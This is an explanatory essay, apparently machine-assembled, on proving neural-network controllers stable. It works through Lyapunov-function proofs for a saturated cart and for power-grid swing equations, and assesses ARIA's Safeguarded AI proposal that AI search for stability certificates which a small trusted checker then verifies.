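# Proving neural-network controllers stable: the limits of closed-form proof and the case for AI search with a small trusted checker

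## The claim, and the notions it rests on

Engineers who put a physical system under automatic control want to know that it is stable, meaning that it settles back to its operating point after a disturbance. For simple controllers, they can often prove this on paper. It is not obvious how to prove it when the controller is a neural network and the system is as large as a national power grid. Because a traditional proof may be out of reach, Ammann proposed that AI search for a mathematical certificate of stability and that a small trusted program check it. The proposal appears in *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 thesis of a research programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA).

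### The grid and its controller

A power grid is a cyber-physical system, in which software, data and decisions interact with a physical process. *Definition and Classification of Power System Stability* (Kundur, Paserba and colleagues, 2004) gives the agreed engineering definition of a grid's stability as its ability, from a given operating condition, to regain an operating equilibrium after a physical disturbance, with practically the whole system intact.

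A turbine turns each generator's rotor, and the electrical load holds it back. While the two torques balance, the speed stays constant. If one generator briefly runs faster than the rest, its rotor moves ahead in angle and takes on some of the slower machines' load, which slows it down. Beyond a certain angle, however, the generator delivers less power as its rotor moves further ahead, so the rotor pulls away from the others and the generator falls out of step.

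Instability in a power grid can do serious harm even without neural networks. On 28 April 2025, a voltage collapse cut off power to Spain and Portugal, where nearly 60 million people live. According to UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), the last supplies returned around 17 hours later. ENTSO-E (2026), the European association of grid operators, attributes the blackout to a combination of factors, including oscillations, gaps in voltage control and cascading generator disconnections. It does not list a neural controller among the causes.

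To prove anything about such a system, one first has to describe it mathematically. Its *state* is a list of numbers that together fix its condition at one instant. For a pendulum, two numbers are enough, the angle and the angular velocity. The *state space* is the set of all values these numbers can take together, and it gains a dimension with every variable, so that a grid with many generators has a state space of many dimensions. The *dynamics* are the rule that gives the rate of change of the state:

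$$\dot{x} = f(x, u)$$

Here $x$ is the state and $u$ is the input a controller can set, for example the power a generator delivers. An *equilibrium* is a state at which the rate of change is zero, such as the pendulum hanging straight down or the grid with all its torques in balance.

A *controller* is a rule $u = \pi(x)$ that turns a measurement of the state $x$ into an input $u$. A thermostat, for example, turns a room's temperature into a command to the boiler, which then changes the temperature. Because the physical system and its controller affect each other, control theorists treat them as one system, the *closed loop*, with dynamics $\dot{x} = f(x, \pi(x))$.

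Here $\pi$ is a *neural network*, a function made of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products, and passes each sum through a fixed curve. Two such curves matter here. The *ReLU*, $\max(0, z)$, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so the graph of a ReLU network consists of flat pieces joined at creases. The *tanh* is a smooth S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1. Training means adjusting the weights until the outputs serve the purpose.

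Researchers already build neural controllers for power grids. *Model-Free Power System Stability Enhancement with Dissipativity-Based Neural Control* (2025) describes one that acts on inverters, the devices that feed solar, wind and battery power into the network. Its state is how far frequency and voltage angle deviate from the post-fault equilibrium. A single central neural network receives these measurements from all the inverters and adjusts how fast each one's frequency changes. *Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids* (2026) uses decentralised control, with a neural network in each wind turbine. An optimiser computes near-optimal responses to disturbances offline, and the networks learn to imitate them under constraints meant to keep the closed loop stable. The test case is a modified 33-node microgrid with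 diesel and wind generation, far smaller than a national grid.

This kind of equipment has also affected what engineers mean by grid stability. A task force formed in 2016 extended the older definitions in *Definition and classification of power system stability* because fast power electronics had changed how grids respond to disturbances.

### Proving stability without following trajectories

Starting from any state, the closed loop traces a path through the state space, called its *trajectory*. Engineers want the equilibrium to have *asymptotic stability*, which requires two things of trajectories that start near it. First, they must stay near it, meaning that for every distance $\epsilon > 0$ there is a distance $\delta > 0$ such that any trajectory starting within $\delta$ of the equilibrium stays within $\epsilon$ of it. Second, they must converge to it over time. A pendulum without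 friction meets only the first condition, because it keeps swinging to the same height, while one with friction meets both. Kundur and colleagues tie their definition of grid stability directly to this notion of stability.

Asymptotic stability concerns starting states close to the equilibrium, but a serious fault can push a grid far from it. The set of all starting states from which the system converges to the equilibrium is the *region of attraction*. For a marble that settles at the bottom of a bowl, the region is the inside of the bowl, up to the rim. According to Kundur and colleagues, a stable grid equilibrium has a finite region of attraction, a larger region helps the grid withstand large disturbances, and the region changes with the operating condition.

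Simulation alone cannot establish all this. Each run follows a single trajectory, and every region of the state space, however small, contains infinitely many starting states, so even a million successful runs leave the states between them untested. One usually can't solve the equations and inspect the answer either. Tedrake (2024), in *Underactuated Robotics*, points out that even a pendulum with friction has no closed-form solution in practice, meaning no formula for its angle over time.

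The pendulum's energy offers a way round this. With mass $m$, length $l$, gravity $g$, friction coefficient $b$ and angle $\theta$, the energy is

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2} m l^2 \dot{\theta}^2 - m g l \cos\theta$$

Differentiating $E$ and substituting the equation of motion gives $\dot{E} = -b\dot{\theta}^2$. Energy never rises, and it falls whenever the pendulum moves, so the pendulum must come to rest. We can conclude this without solving for the pendulum's path.

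A *Lyapunov function* extends this idea to systems where mechanical energy is no help. It is a function $V$ that assigns a number to every state, and in the version that proves asymptotic stability it meets three conditions:

- $V(x) = 0$ at the equilibrium.
- $V(x) > 0$ at every other state of the region.
- $\dot{V}(x) = \nabla V(x) \cdot f(x, \pi(x)) < 0$ at every other state of the region.

The third is the *decrease condition*. The pendulum's energy, shifted by a constant so that it is zero at the bottom, fails this condition only because the pendulum loses no energy at the instant it stands still at the top of each swing. LaSalle's theorem covers this case, because the pendulum cannot remain still unless it is already at an equilibrium.

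The method works because the third condition can be checked at each state separately. $\nabla V$ is the gradient of $V$, the direction in which it rises fastest, and $f(x, \pi(x))$ is the direction in which the system moves. Their product is the rate at which $V$ changes as the system passes through $x$. This rate depends only on $x$, not on where the trajectory came from or where it will go. A proof therefore has to show that one inequality holds at every state of a region, instead of following infinitely many trajectories, each infinitely long. Stanford's *Basic Lyapunov theory* (2009) describes this as drawing conclusions about trajectories "without finding the trajectories".

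To prove that the conditions suffice, suppose that $V$ falls along a trajectory but levels off at some value $\epsilon$ above zero. The trajectory then stays forever among states where $V$ lies between $\epsilon$ and its starting value. If these states form a closed and bounded set, $V$ falls at a rate of at least some $a > 0$ everywhere on it. After a time longer than the starting value divided by $a$, $V$ would be below zero, which the first two conditions rule out. So $V$ must go to zero, and the state must go to the equilibrium.

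One of Tedrake's examples has a single state variable and dynamics $\dot{x} = -x + x^3$. With $V = \tfrac{1}{2}x^2$, the derivative is $\dot{V} = -x^2 + x^4$, which is negative exactly when $x$ is nonzero and lies between −1 and 1. The system converges to zero from every starting point in that interval, which is the whole region of attraction. With more variables, a trajectory can leave the region where the decrease condition holds even while $V$ is falling. The guarantee therefore covers only a bounded set of the form $V(x) \le \rho$, for some number $\rho$, that lies entirely inside that region. Tedrake uses such sets as estimates of the region of attraction.

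None of this provides a $V$. A Lund University lecture describes the method as replacing the problem of solving the differential equation with the problem of finding a Lyapunov function. Existence is often not the obstacle. A Stanford source shows that if every trajectory converges exponentially fast, the integral of the squared distance from the equilibrium along the trajectory is a Lyapunov function. But evaluating this integral requires the trajectories, which the method was meant to avoid computing.

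A neural controller makes the search harder because the network $\pi$ appears in the decrease condition. Proving the inequality therefore requires reasoning about every layer of the network at every state in the region.

### ARIA's argument

The argument appears in the infrastructure part of the thesis, which ARIA labels TA1.2 and which deals with software for storing and checking formal proofs. Ammann argues that once a neural network controls a physical process, there are too many possible states, and the dynamics are too "entangled", for methods that computer scientists developed to verify discrete programs written by hand. She gives two examples where a closed-form proof may be intractable, which are showing that a neural network keeps a power grid stable and showing that a complex concurrent program preserves its invariants, the properties that must always hold, in whatever order its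 parts run. Here, a *closed-form proof* of stability is one whose Lyapunov function is a written formula and whose inequalities follow by a derivation that a person can read.

Her alternative is the *neural certificate*. A certificate is a mathematical object whose validity implies the property wanted, and Lyapunov functions are her standard example. A neural certificate is one that is itself a trained network. The argument breaks down into five premises:

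1. For large systems with neural controllers, finding a closed-form proof of stability may be intractable.
2. A compact certificate can be trained for systems where nobody could write one by hand.
3. Checking a certificate is far cheaper than finding it.
4. The program that does the checking stays small enough to trust.
5. AI can do the search.

Ammann states the first premise tentatively. She writes that finding such a proof "may not be tractable", but does not claim that no proof exists. She states the second more firmly, writing that for some systems, writing a certificate by hand is "hopeless" but training one is tractable. She does not name these systems, and the passage cites no particular result for any of the five premises, though the reading list at the end of the thesis includes work on neural Lyapunov functions.

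The first premise is the reason to look for another method. The second and fifth concern whether suitable certificates will be found. The third and fourth concern trust. If a small program can check a certificate reliably and with modest computation, nobody has to trust the AI that produced it, because the program will reject a bad candidate. Ammann also wants the infrastructure to save the counterexamples, which are the states where a failed certificate breaks its conditions, and use them in the next round of search.

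### From gatekeeper to toolkit

The division of labour between an untrusted searcher and a trusted checker predates the 2026 thesis. David "davidad" Dalrymple, the programme's first director, set it out in the original thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), whose first version appeared in February 2024. He built the programme around a "gatekeeper", an AI meant to understand the real-world consequences of another AI's actions and keep that AI within agreed limits. The gatekeeper was to have three AI components. The first would help people write a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world and a specification of what counts as safe. The second would search for proofs and produce certificates for a formally verified checker. The third would train a network suited to such proofs. Balancing electricity grids was first in the list of possible demonstrations.

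Dalrymple hedged too. In 2024 he wanted black-box AI to do the hard work of finding proofs, but added that "the feasibility of this is uncertain". ARIA therefore also explored a weaker kind of certificate, the record of a randomised calculation whose answer is only probably or approximately right. Dalrymple's doubt was about AI search itself, whereas the doubt in the 2026 passage is about the closed-form proofs that AI search is supposed to replace.

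The pace of AI progress changed in between. ARIA had set aside £18m for a team to develop the specialised machine learning that the gatekeeper needed. In ARIA's November 2025 interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, Dalrymple said that the last four or five frontier models had exceeded his expectations, and that he now expected many of the needed capabilities to arrive by default. ARIA cancelled that part of the programme and moved the money into the toolkit for modelling and proof. It also widened the toolkit's purpose from controlling cyber-physical systems to mathematical assurance in general, including the verification of software and hardware. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, gives a second reason for the new thesis, which is that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely.

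ARIA has also changed which applications it funds. According to its *Safeguarded AI* programme page, it has cancelled a planned second call for cyber-physical projects, although the first-phase projects will run to their scheduled end. The money now goes to cybersecurity, with £22m for eight projects that test whether AI can help prove production-grade software and hardware secure. ARIA still lists grid balancing among the domains where it might demonstrate its tools, and Ammann expects to push into energy and other physical systems as the tools mature.

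## What a closed-form stability proof is, and where one succeeds

The first premise of Ammann's argument concerns closed-form proofs, and "closed form" can mean three different things:

- a formula for the trajectories, which gives the state at any later time from the starting state
- a formula for the Lyapunov function $V$
- a derivation, short enough for a person to follow, showing that $V$ meets its conditions

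The premise concerns the formula for $V$ and the derivation. The proof does not need a formula for the trajectories, as the pendulum showed. A formula for $V$ does not guarantee a readable derivation. A trained network with ten thousand weights is a formula that could be printed out, but nobody could derive the decrease condition from it by hand.

For some broad classes of system, no algorithm can decide stability in every case, so a closed-form stability proof has to exploit something particular about the system. Three examples illustrate what that might be: a cart with a linear controller, the same cart with a very small neural controller, and a power grid with any number of generators.

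### A cart with a linear controller

A cart of unit mass rolls without friction along a track. Its position is $x_1$ and its velocity is $x_2$. A motor pushes it with force $u = -x_1 - x_2$, which pulls the cart back towards zero and also brakes it. The closed loop is

$$\dot{x}_1 = x_2, \qquad \dot{x}_2 = -x_1 - x_2$$

For a linear system it is enough to try a quadratic function with unknown coefficients, $V = a x_1^2 + b x_1 x_2 + c x_2^2$. Differentiating along the dynamics gives

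$$\dot{V} = -b\,x_1^2 + (2a - b - 2c)\,x_1 x_2 + (b - 2c)\,x_2^2$$

Suppose we want $\dot{V} = -(x_1^2 + x_2^2)$, which is negative everywhere except at the equilibrium. Matching coefficients gives $b = 1$, then $c = 1$, then $a = 1.5$, so

$$V = 1.5x_1^2 + x_1x_2 + x_2^2 = (x_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}x_1)^2 + 1.25x_1^2$$

The right-hand form is a sum of squares that vanishes only at zero, so $V$ is positive at every other state. The cart therefore returns to zero from any starting position and velocity.

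The same recipe works for any number of variables. If the dynamics are $\dot{x} = Ax$ for a matrix $A$, one looks for $V = x^\top P x$ and solves the *Lyapunov equation*

$$A^\top P + PA = -Q$$

where $Q$ is a chosen positive definite matrix, such as the identity. This is a set of linear equations in the entries of $P$, and it has a positive definite solution exactly when the system is asymptotically stable. With 1,000 variables $P$ has about half a million distinct entries. Nobody would read them all, but the reasoning is the same as for the cart and a computer does the arithmetic.

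Linear systems also have a formula for their trajectories. The cart's position is $e^{-t/2}$ times a combination of $\cos(\sqrt{3}t/2)$ and $\sin(\sqrt{3}t/2)$, a fading oscillation. So this system has a closed form in all three senses, which is rare for nonlinear systems.

### The smallest neural controller

A real motor has a maximum force. Suppose it is 1, so that the controller becomes $u = -\text{sat}(x_1 + x_2)$, where

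$$\text{sat}(z) = \text{ReLU}(z+1) - \text{ReLU}(z-1) - 1$$

This function equals $z$ between −1 and 1, and is −1 below that range and 1 above it. The controller is a neural network with one hidden layer of two ReLU units. It divides the plane of positions and velocities into three strips. In the middle strip the cart behaves as before, and in the outer two the motor pushes with full force.

The quadratic $V$ no longer works everywhere. At position 2 and velocity 2, the cart is moving away from zero and the motor can push back with a force of only 1. The derivative there is

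$$\dot{V} = (3x_1 + x_2)\,x_2 + (x_1 + 2x_2)\,u = 8 \cdot 2 + 6 \cdot (-1) = 10$$

so $V$ rises. One can still use it close to the equilibrium. On the set $V \le \rho$, the sum $x_1 + x_2$ reaches at most $\sqrt{1.2\rho}$, so for $\rho$ up to $5/6 \approx 0.833$ the controller never saturates and the linear proof applies unchanged. A more careful calculation shows that $V$ keeps falling a little way into the outer strips, up to $\rho \approx 1.84$, but no further. The state at position 2 and velocity 2 has $V = 14$.

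This failure doesn't mean that the cart is unstable. It means that we have the wrong $V$. Write $y = x_1 + x_2$ and try

$$V = \tfrac{1}{2}x_2^2 + \int_0^y \text{sat}(s)\,ds$$

The first term is the cart's kinetic energy. The integral equals $y^2/2$ in the middle strip and $|y| - 1/2$ outside it, so it grows more slowly where the motor has reached its limit. Since $\dot{x}_2 = -\text{sat}(y)$ and $\dot{y} = x_2 - \text{sat}(y)$,

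$$\dot{V} = -x_2\,\text{sat}(y) + \text{sat}(y)\,\big(x_2 - \text{sat}(y)\big) = -\text{sat}(y)^2$$

The new function never rises. At position 2 and velocity 2, it falls at a rate of 1, while the old function rose at a rate of 10.

On the line $y = 0$, $\dot{V} = 0$ even though the cart may be moving. The decrease condition therefore fails, as it did for the pendulum's energy, and *LaSalle's principle* again supplies the missing step. If $V$ never rises and the trajectory stays in a bounded set, the principle guarantees that the trajectory approaches the states from which $\dot{V}$ can stay at zero forever. If the equilibrium is the only such state, the system converges to it.

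$V$ cannot fall without bound, so it levels off at some value $c$. The trajectory is bounded, so it keeps returning ever closer to certain states, called limit states, and $V$ must equal $c$ at each of them. A trajectory that starts at a limit state passes only through limit states, so $V = c$ and therefore $\dot{V} = 0$ all along it.

For the cart, $\dot{V} = 0$ requires $y = 0$, and $y$ stays at zero only if $\dot{y} = 0$ too. Since $\dot{y} = x_2$ on the line $y = 0$, staying there requires $x_2 = 0$ and therefore $x_1 = 0$. From every other point on the line, the cart leaves the line at once. The new $V$ grows without limit in every direction, so its level sets are bounded, and the cart converges to zero from every starting state.

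It is also possible to avoid LaSalle's principle with a slightly longer formula. Chitour (2021), in *Stabilisation of the complex double integrator*, gives one that he credits to a 1993 doctoral thesis by Y. Yang. In the cart's variables it is

$$V = x_2^2 + \int_0^{x_1 + x_2} \text{sat}(s)\,ds + \int_0^{x_1} \text{sat}(s)\,ds$$

with derivative $-\text{sat}(x_1+x_2)^2 - x_2\big(\text{sat}(x_1+x_2) - \text{sat}(x_1)\big)$. Because sat never decreases, the second product is never negative, and the whole expression is zero only at the equilibrium.

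The calculation of $\dot{V} = -\text{sat}(y)^2$ does not depend on the network having two hidden units. If we replace sat with any function $\sigma$ that a network computes from $y$, the same algebra gives $\dot{V} = -\sigma(y)^2$. The proof still works if $\sigma(y)$ always has the same sign as $y$ and its integral grows without limit in both directions. A network with a million ReLU units could meet these conditions, and a person could still read the proof, because it relies on the sign of the output and does not require checking each activation region.

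A related approach requires only bounds on each unit. *Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids* applies it to the microgrid controller described earlier. The paper separates the network's activation functions from its weights, bounds each activation function with quadratic inequalities, and derives Lyapunov conditions from those bounds.

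### A grid with any number of generators

*Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Primary Frequency Control* (Cui, Jiang and Zhang, 2020) showed that an argument similar to the one for carts works for a standard model of a power grid. The paper's controllers act on solar panels, batteries and other devices that connect through inverters. When frequency deviates, these devices change the power they supply within moments. Engineers call this response primary frequency control.

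The model consists of the *swing equations*. For the generator at each node, or *bus*, $i$ of the network,

$$\dot{\theta}_i = \omega_i, \qquad M_i\,\dot{\omega}_i = p_i - D_i\,\omega_i - u_i(\omega_i) - \sum_j B_{ij}\sin(\theta_i - \theta_j)$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the rotor's angle and $\omega_i$ is how far its frequency deviates from the nominal 50 or 60 Hz. $M_i$ is the rotor's inertia, $p_i$ is the net power entering at the bus, and $D_i$ is the natural damping. The controller's output $u_i$ is the power that the inverters hold back when frequency is too high, or add when it is too low. The last term is the power flowing out along the lines, where $B_{ij}$ is the strength of the line between buses $i$ and $j$. The sine peaks when the angles at the two buses differ by 90 degrees, and beyond that a generator can fall out of step.

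A grid with $n$ generators has $2n$ variables in this model, and no formula for its trajectories. It does have an energy. To keep the algebra short, suppose that the power entering the grid balances the power leaving it, so that the equilibrium has $\omega_i = 0$ everywhere and angles $\theta_i^*$. Writing $\theta_{ij}$ for $\theta_i - \theta_j$, the energy function is

$$V = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i M_i\omega_i^2 \;-\; \sum_{\text{lines}} B_{ij}\big(\cos\theta_{ij} - \cos\theta_{ij}^*\big) \;-\; \sum_i p_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)$$

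The first sum is the kinetic energy of the rotors. The other two together are a potential energy, as if each line were a spring between two rotors. Like the cart's second $V$, this function combines a quadratic term with the integral of a force. Control theorists call this combination the Lur'e–Postnikov form, and *Lyapunov functions of Lur'e-Postnikov form for structure preserving models of power systems* (1989) develops such energy functions for grids.

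When the state changes, the kinetic energy changes at the rate

$$\sum_i \omega_i\Big(p_i - D_i\omega_i - u_i(\omega_i) - \sum_j B_{ij}\sin\theta_{ij}\Big)$$

and the potential energy changes at the rate

$$\sum_i \omega_i\Big(\sum_j B_{ij}\sin\theta_{ij} - p_i\Big)$$

On adding the two, every term that involves a line or a power injection cancels, which leaves

$$\dot{V} = -\sum_i D_i\,\omega_i^2 - \sum_i \omega_i\,u_i(\omega_i)$$

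Suppose that each $u_i$ increases with $\omega_i$ and equals zero at $\omega_i = 0$. Then $u_i(\omega_i)$ has the same sign as $\omega_i$, so their product is never negative, and $\dot{V} \le 0$. This holds for any number of generators, any network layout, and any values of $M_i$, $D_i$ and $B_{ij}$, as long as inertia and damping are positive.

LaSalle's principle finishes the proof. $\dot{V} = 0$ only when every $\omega_i$ is zero, and the frequencies can stay at zero only if power balances at every bus, which makes the state an equilibrium. Cui and colleagues show that there is exactly one equilibrium at which connected buses differ by less than 90 degrees. In that range all the cosines are positive, so the potential energy curves upwards and has its minimum there. (Turning all the angles by the same amount changes nothing physically, so we count such states as one.)

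If supply and demand do not quite balance, the grid settles at a common nonzero frequency deviation $\omega^*$. The controller's contribution to $\dot{V}$ is then a sum of terms $-(\omega_i - \omega^*)\big(u_i(\omega_i) - u_i(\omega^*)\big)$. Having the right sign is no longer enough, because $u_i$ must increase over its whole domain to keep each term from being positive for every possible $\omega^*$.

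Cui and colleagues use a somewhat longer $V$, with a small cross term between angles and frequencies, to prove that convergence is exponentially fast. They also state that the region of attraction includes every state in which the angles of connected buses differ by less than 90 degrees, at any frequency. This claim is too strong, because a rotor turning much too fast can swing past 90 degrees while $V$ is still falling, just as a pendulum pushed hard enough goes over the top. As usual, the argument covers only bounded sets $V \le \rho$, here those inside the 90-degree limits, but these are still much larger than a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium.

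*Lyapunov Functions Family Approach to Transient Stability Assessment* (2014) shows that the energy is one member of a large family of Lyapunov functions for the grid, all with terms that resemble kinetic and potential energy. If the energy certifies too small a region around some equilibrium, using another member as $V$ may certify a larger region.

### Building the condition into the network

A ReLU network's output can easily be made to increase with its input. Cui and colleagues use a single hidden layer whose units switch on one after another as the frequency deviation grows. The slope of the output at any point is the sum of the weights of the units that are on, so the output never falls as long as all these running sums are non-negative. Another set of units does the same for negative deviations. Two more ReLUs cap the output at the inverter's limits, as sat capped the motor's force.

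The designers prove stability once for the whole family, before training begins. The training algorithm can then adjust the weights freely within this family, and nobody has to verify the trained network afterwards. The restriction sacrifices little flexibility, because these networks can approximate arbitrarily well any bounded increasing function that passes through zero and has bounded slope.

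Cui and colleagues tested the controllers on a standard model of the New England grid with 39 buses and 10 generators. They trained one set of networks with the increasing structure and another without it. The training loss leveled off for both sets and showed no sign of a problem. But in simulation the unconstrained controllers produced large, growing oscillations, while the increasing ones kept the grid stable. The unconstrained controllers had performed well in training, but training covered only two-second runs from a limited set of starting states. Across a range of starting conditions, the increasing networks had an average loss about 11% lower than the best linear controller.

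According to *Control-Oriented System Identification* (2025), a review of ways to learn models for control, others have since used increasing networks to guarantee stability in both frequency and voltage control. In *Learning-Augmented Primal-Dual Control Design for Secondary Frequency Regulation*, Yu, Bansal and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to secondary control, the slower process that returns frequency to its nominal value after primary control has stopped the fall. They also aim to have the generators share the work at the lowest total cost.

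Yu and colleagues start from the idea that the grid can act as part of an optimisation algorithm. They write down the problem of restoring the frequency at least cost, then design the controller so that the grid's physics and the controller's internal variables together carry out the steps of a standard method for solving it. In this loop, the neural network $f$ converts an internal variable $s$ into the power command $u = f(s)$. If $f$ is strictly increasing, a change of variables makes the problem convex, even though it looks non-convex when written in terms of $s$. They use this to prove that the closed loop converges to the optimum from any starting point.

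This explains why such proofs often use increasing functions, which Yu and colleagues say earlier work had mostly assumed. The convergence result, however, depends on a simpler grid model that replaces $\sin(\theta_i - \theta_j)$ with $\theta_i - \theta_j$, which is accurate for small angles. In that linear model, a line's pull keeps growing however far apart the rotors drift, so no generator can fall out of step. Convergence "from any starting point" in this model is therefore little evidence of how a real grid behaves after large faults, when the region of attraction matters most.

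### What breaks the grid proof

The proof depends on the line terms canceling and on the sign of $\omega_i\,u_i(\omega_i)$. Fairly ordinary features of real grids prevent the cancellation or change the sign.

The swing equations above assume that lines have no resistance. Resistance adds a term of the form $G_{ij}\cos(\theta_i - \theta_j)$ to the power leaving bus $i$, and the forces then no longer come from a potential energy. For forces $F_i$ and $F_j$ to come from a potential, the effect of $\theta_j$ on $F_i$ must equal the effect of $\theta_i$ on $F_j$. A lossless line meets this condition because both effects are $B_{ij}\cos\theta_{ij}$. For the resistive term, they are $-G_{ij}\sin\theta_{ij}$ and $+G_{ij}\sin\theta_{ij}$. The energy assigned to a state would then depend on the path the rotors took to reach it, so it isn't a function of the state. *Distributed Stability Conditions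 for Power Systems with Heterogeneous Nonlinear Bus Dynamics* (2019) identifies this path dependence as the obstacle to a well-defined Lyapunov function.

Narasimhamurthi (1984), in *On the existence of energy function for power systems with transmission losses*, showed that a small correction to the standard energy generally fails, even when losses are small. As losses shrink to zero, a Lyapunov function for the lossy grid does not in general turn smoothly into the standard energy, so one needs a substantially different function. Chiang (1989), in *Study of the existence of energy functions for power systems with losses*, then proved that no general energy function exists for grids with several generators and lossy lines. He also proved that when losses are small, an energy function does exist on a bounded part of the state space. He concluded that any general procedure for constructing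 one must include a step that checks whether it exists.

Chiang's theorem rules out a single Lyapunov-function formula for all lossy grids, but a particular lossy grid may still have a Lyapunov function. In practice, engineers use approximations. One common method, which *Approaching the Transient Stability Boundary of a Power System* (2021) also uses, assumes that the rotor angles move in a straight line and integrates along it. *Smooth perturbation on a classical energy function* (Bretas, London and colleagues, 2005) reports that such approximations give good estimates of how long a grid can tolerate a fault, although they are not Lyapunov functions and so can't prove that the grid is stable.

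How much this matters depends on the part of the grid. *Convexity of Energy-Like Functions* (2015) describes lossless lines and constant power injections as standard assumptions, fairly well justified for high-voltage transmission. Resistance matters more on the low-voltage lines that reach homes, where many of the new devices connect. ARIA has funded an Oxford project, SAGEflex, to coordinate electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries through learned controllers. The University of Oxford says in *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* that a lack of safety guarantees has kept grid operators from adopting this kind of control.

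**Controllers that read many buses.** In the proof, each controller responds only to the frequency at its own bus. Suppose instead that the controller at bus 1 responds to the frequency at bus 2, with $u_1 = k\omega_2$, and that bus 2 has no controller. Then

$$\dot{V} = -D_1\omega_1^2 - D_2\omega_2^2 - k\,\omega_1\omega_2$$

If one generator runs fast by one unit and the other slow by one unit, this equals $k - D_1 - D_2$, which is positive whenever $k$ exceeds the total damping.

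The proof still works when controllers read many buses, provided that their outputs together satisfy $\sum_i (\omega_i - \omega^*)\big(u_i(\omega) - u_i(\omega^*)\big) \ge 0$, where $u_i$ may now depend on all the frequencies. A network meets this condition if its outputs are the gradient of a convex function, and *Control-Oriented System Identification* describes networks of this kind. The controllers of Yu and colleagues also exchange information between neighbouring buses, in the pattern that their optimisation algorithm prescribes. But nothing guarantees that an unconstrained central network, which takes in frequencies and angles from across the grid, satisfies such a condition.

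**Inverter and generator dynamics.** An inverter estimates the frequency with a circuit called a phase-locked loop, which takes time to respond. The controller acts on this estimate $\hat{\omega}_i$, which can briefly have the opposite sign from the true $\omega_i$, making $\omega_i\,u_i(\hat{\omega}_i)$ negative. The grid may still be stable, but the proof no longer covers this case. Cui and colleagues included phase-locked loops, turbine governors and a more detailed generator model in their simulations, and the increasing controllers still worked well. These results are encouraging, but they come from a finite number of runs.

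*Distributed Stability Conditions* goes some way towards proving more. It allows a different kind of device at every bus and requires each one to meet a local condition, with a tolerance that depends on the network and seems to shrink as the grid becomes more heavily loaded. The result is a theorem for lossless grids, but for lossy grids it relies on the same kind of approximate energy function that engineers use. *Equilibrium-Independent Passivity of Power Systems* (2023) uses a different method and has a similar limitation. It gives a proof for a more detailed generator model on lossless lines, but only simulations of a nine-bus grid for the lossy case.

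**Delay.** If measurement and communication take a time $\tau$, the controller at time $t$ acts on $\omega_i(t - \tau)$. By then the deviation may have changed sign, so that the controller pushes the wrong way. Take a single generator with no damping, no neighbours and the increasing controller $u = k\omega$. Its dynamics are

$$M\dot{\omega}(t) = -k\,\omega(t - \tau)$$

and its oscillations grow once $k\tau/M$ exceeds $\pi/2$. Damping raises this threshold but doesn't remove it. So for any delay, however short, some increasing controllers are steep enough to destabilise the generator, and the claim that *every* increasing controller is safe becomes false. The state also becomes more complicated, because the future now depends on everything $\omega$ did over the last $\tau$ seconds. $V$ has to be a function of that whole stretch of history.

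### Structure and dimension

The cart can separate the effect of structure from that of size more cleanly. Suppose the motor sets how quickly the force changes, again with a limit of 1, instead of setting the force itself, so that the state has three variables. According to Chitour, it has been known since 1969 that no controller of the form $-\text{sat}(k_1x_1 + k_2x_2 + k_3x_3)$ can bring such a system to rest from every starting state, although any positive gains work with two variables. No proof can be found for the three-variable case because the claim is false. A controller that nests one saturation inside another, which amounts to a deeper ReLU network, does succeed.

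Extra variables do not always make matters worse. Chitour's main theorem is about a system with four variables, in which two oscillators have the same natural frequency and the motor acts on one, which drives the other. A single saturated linear controller is enough for this system. The proof takes about fifteen pages because the natural candidate for $V$, adapted from the cart, rises at some states. Chitour instead shows that when the system is far from equilibrium, this function falls over suitably chosen stretches of time. By contrast, the strict cart formula carries over almost unchanged to an object moving in any number of directions, if the limit applies to the overall size of the force. With $n$ directions there are $2n$ variables, and the proof stays as short as before.

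For these systems, the number of variables is a poor guide to whether a closed-form proof exists. The grid proof works for any number of generators because the lines only pass energy between them and each controller can only take energy out. With resistance, the energy function no longer exists, even for a few generators. Of the two difficulties Ammann names, size and entanglement, entanglement is the obstacle here.

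This weakens her first premise as a claim about neural controllers of power grids in general, since some of them have a proof that fits on a page. The premise remains plausible for controllers trained for performance alone, on grids with lossy lines, delays and many kinds of device. A proof that relies on special structure also tends not to be much use elsewhere. In *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) similarly criticize many earlier methods of verifying neural controllers for assuming a particular kind of system or certificate, which makes them hard to transfer to another. A designer who can choose the controller's structure may therefore get a closed-form proof with little work, but someone who has to certify an existing network on a realistic grid usually cannot.

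## What is provably hard or undecidable about stability

The cart and the grid have closed-form proofs because their structure suggests a Lyapunov function. Engineers would prefer a general method that takes the equations of any closed loop and either proves the system stable or reports that it is unstable. Mathematicians have proved that no such method exists for several classes of system, and they have strong reasons to think that any such method for other classes must be very slow on some inputs.

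### Existence without a formula

Lyapunov's method argues from a function $V$ to stability. *Converse theorems* argue in the other direction. Around the middle of the twentieth century, José Luis Massera and Jaroslav Kurzweil proved that if the dynamics are smooth and the equilibrium is asymptotically stable, then a smooth Lyapunov function exists. One construction adds up a measure of distance from the equilibrium over the whole future of a trajectory:

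$$V(x_0) = \int_0^\infty G(\|x(t)\|)\,dt$$

Here $x(t)$ is the trajectory that starts at $x_0$, and $G$ is an increasing function with $G(0) = 0$ that is flat enough near zero to keep the integral finite. As the state moves along the trajectory, the integral loses its initial part, so $V$ falls at the rate $G(\|x\|)$. This $V$ generalises the integral of squared distance described earlier and, like it, cannot be evaluated without the trajectories.

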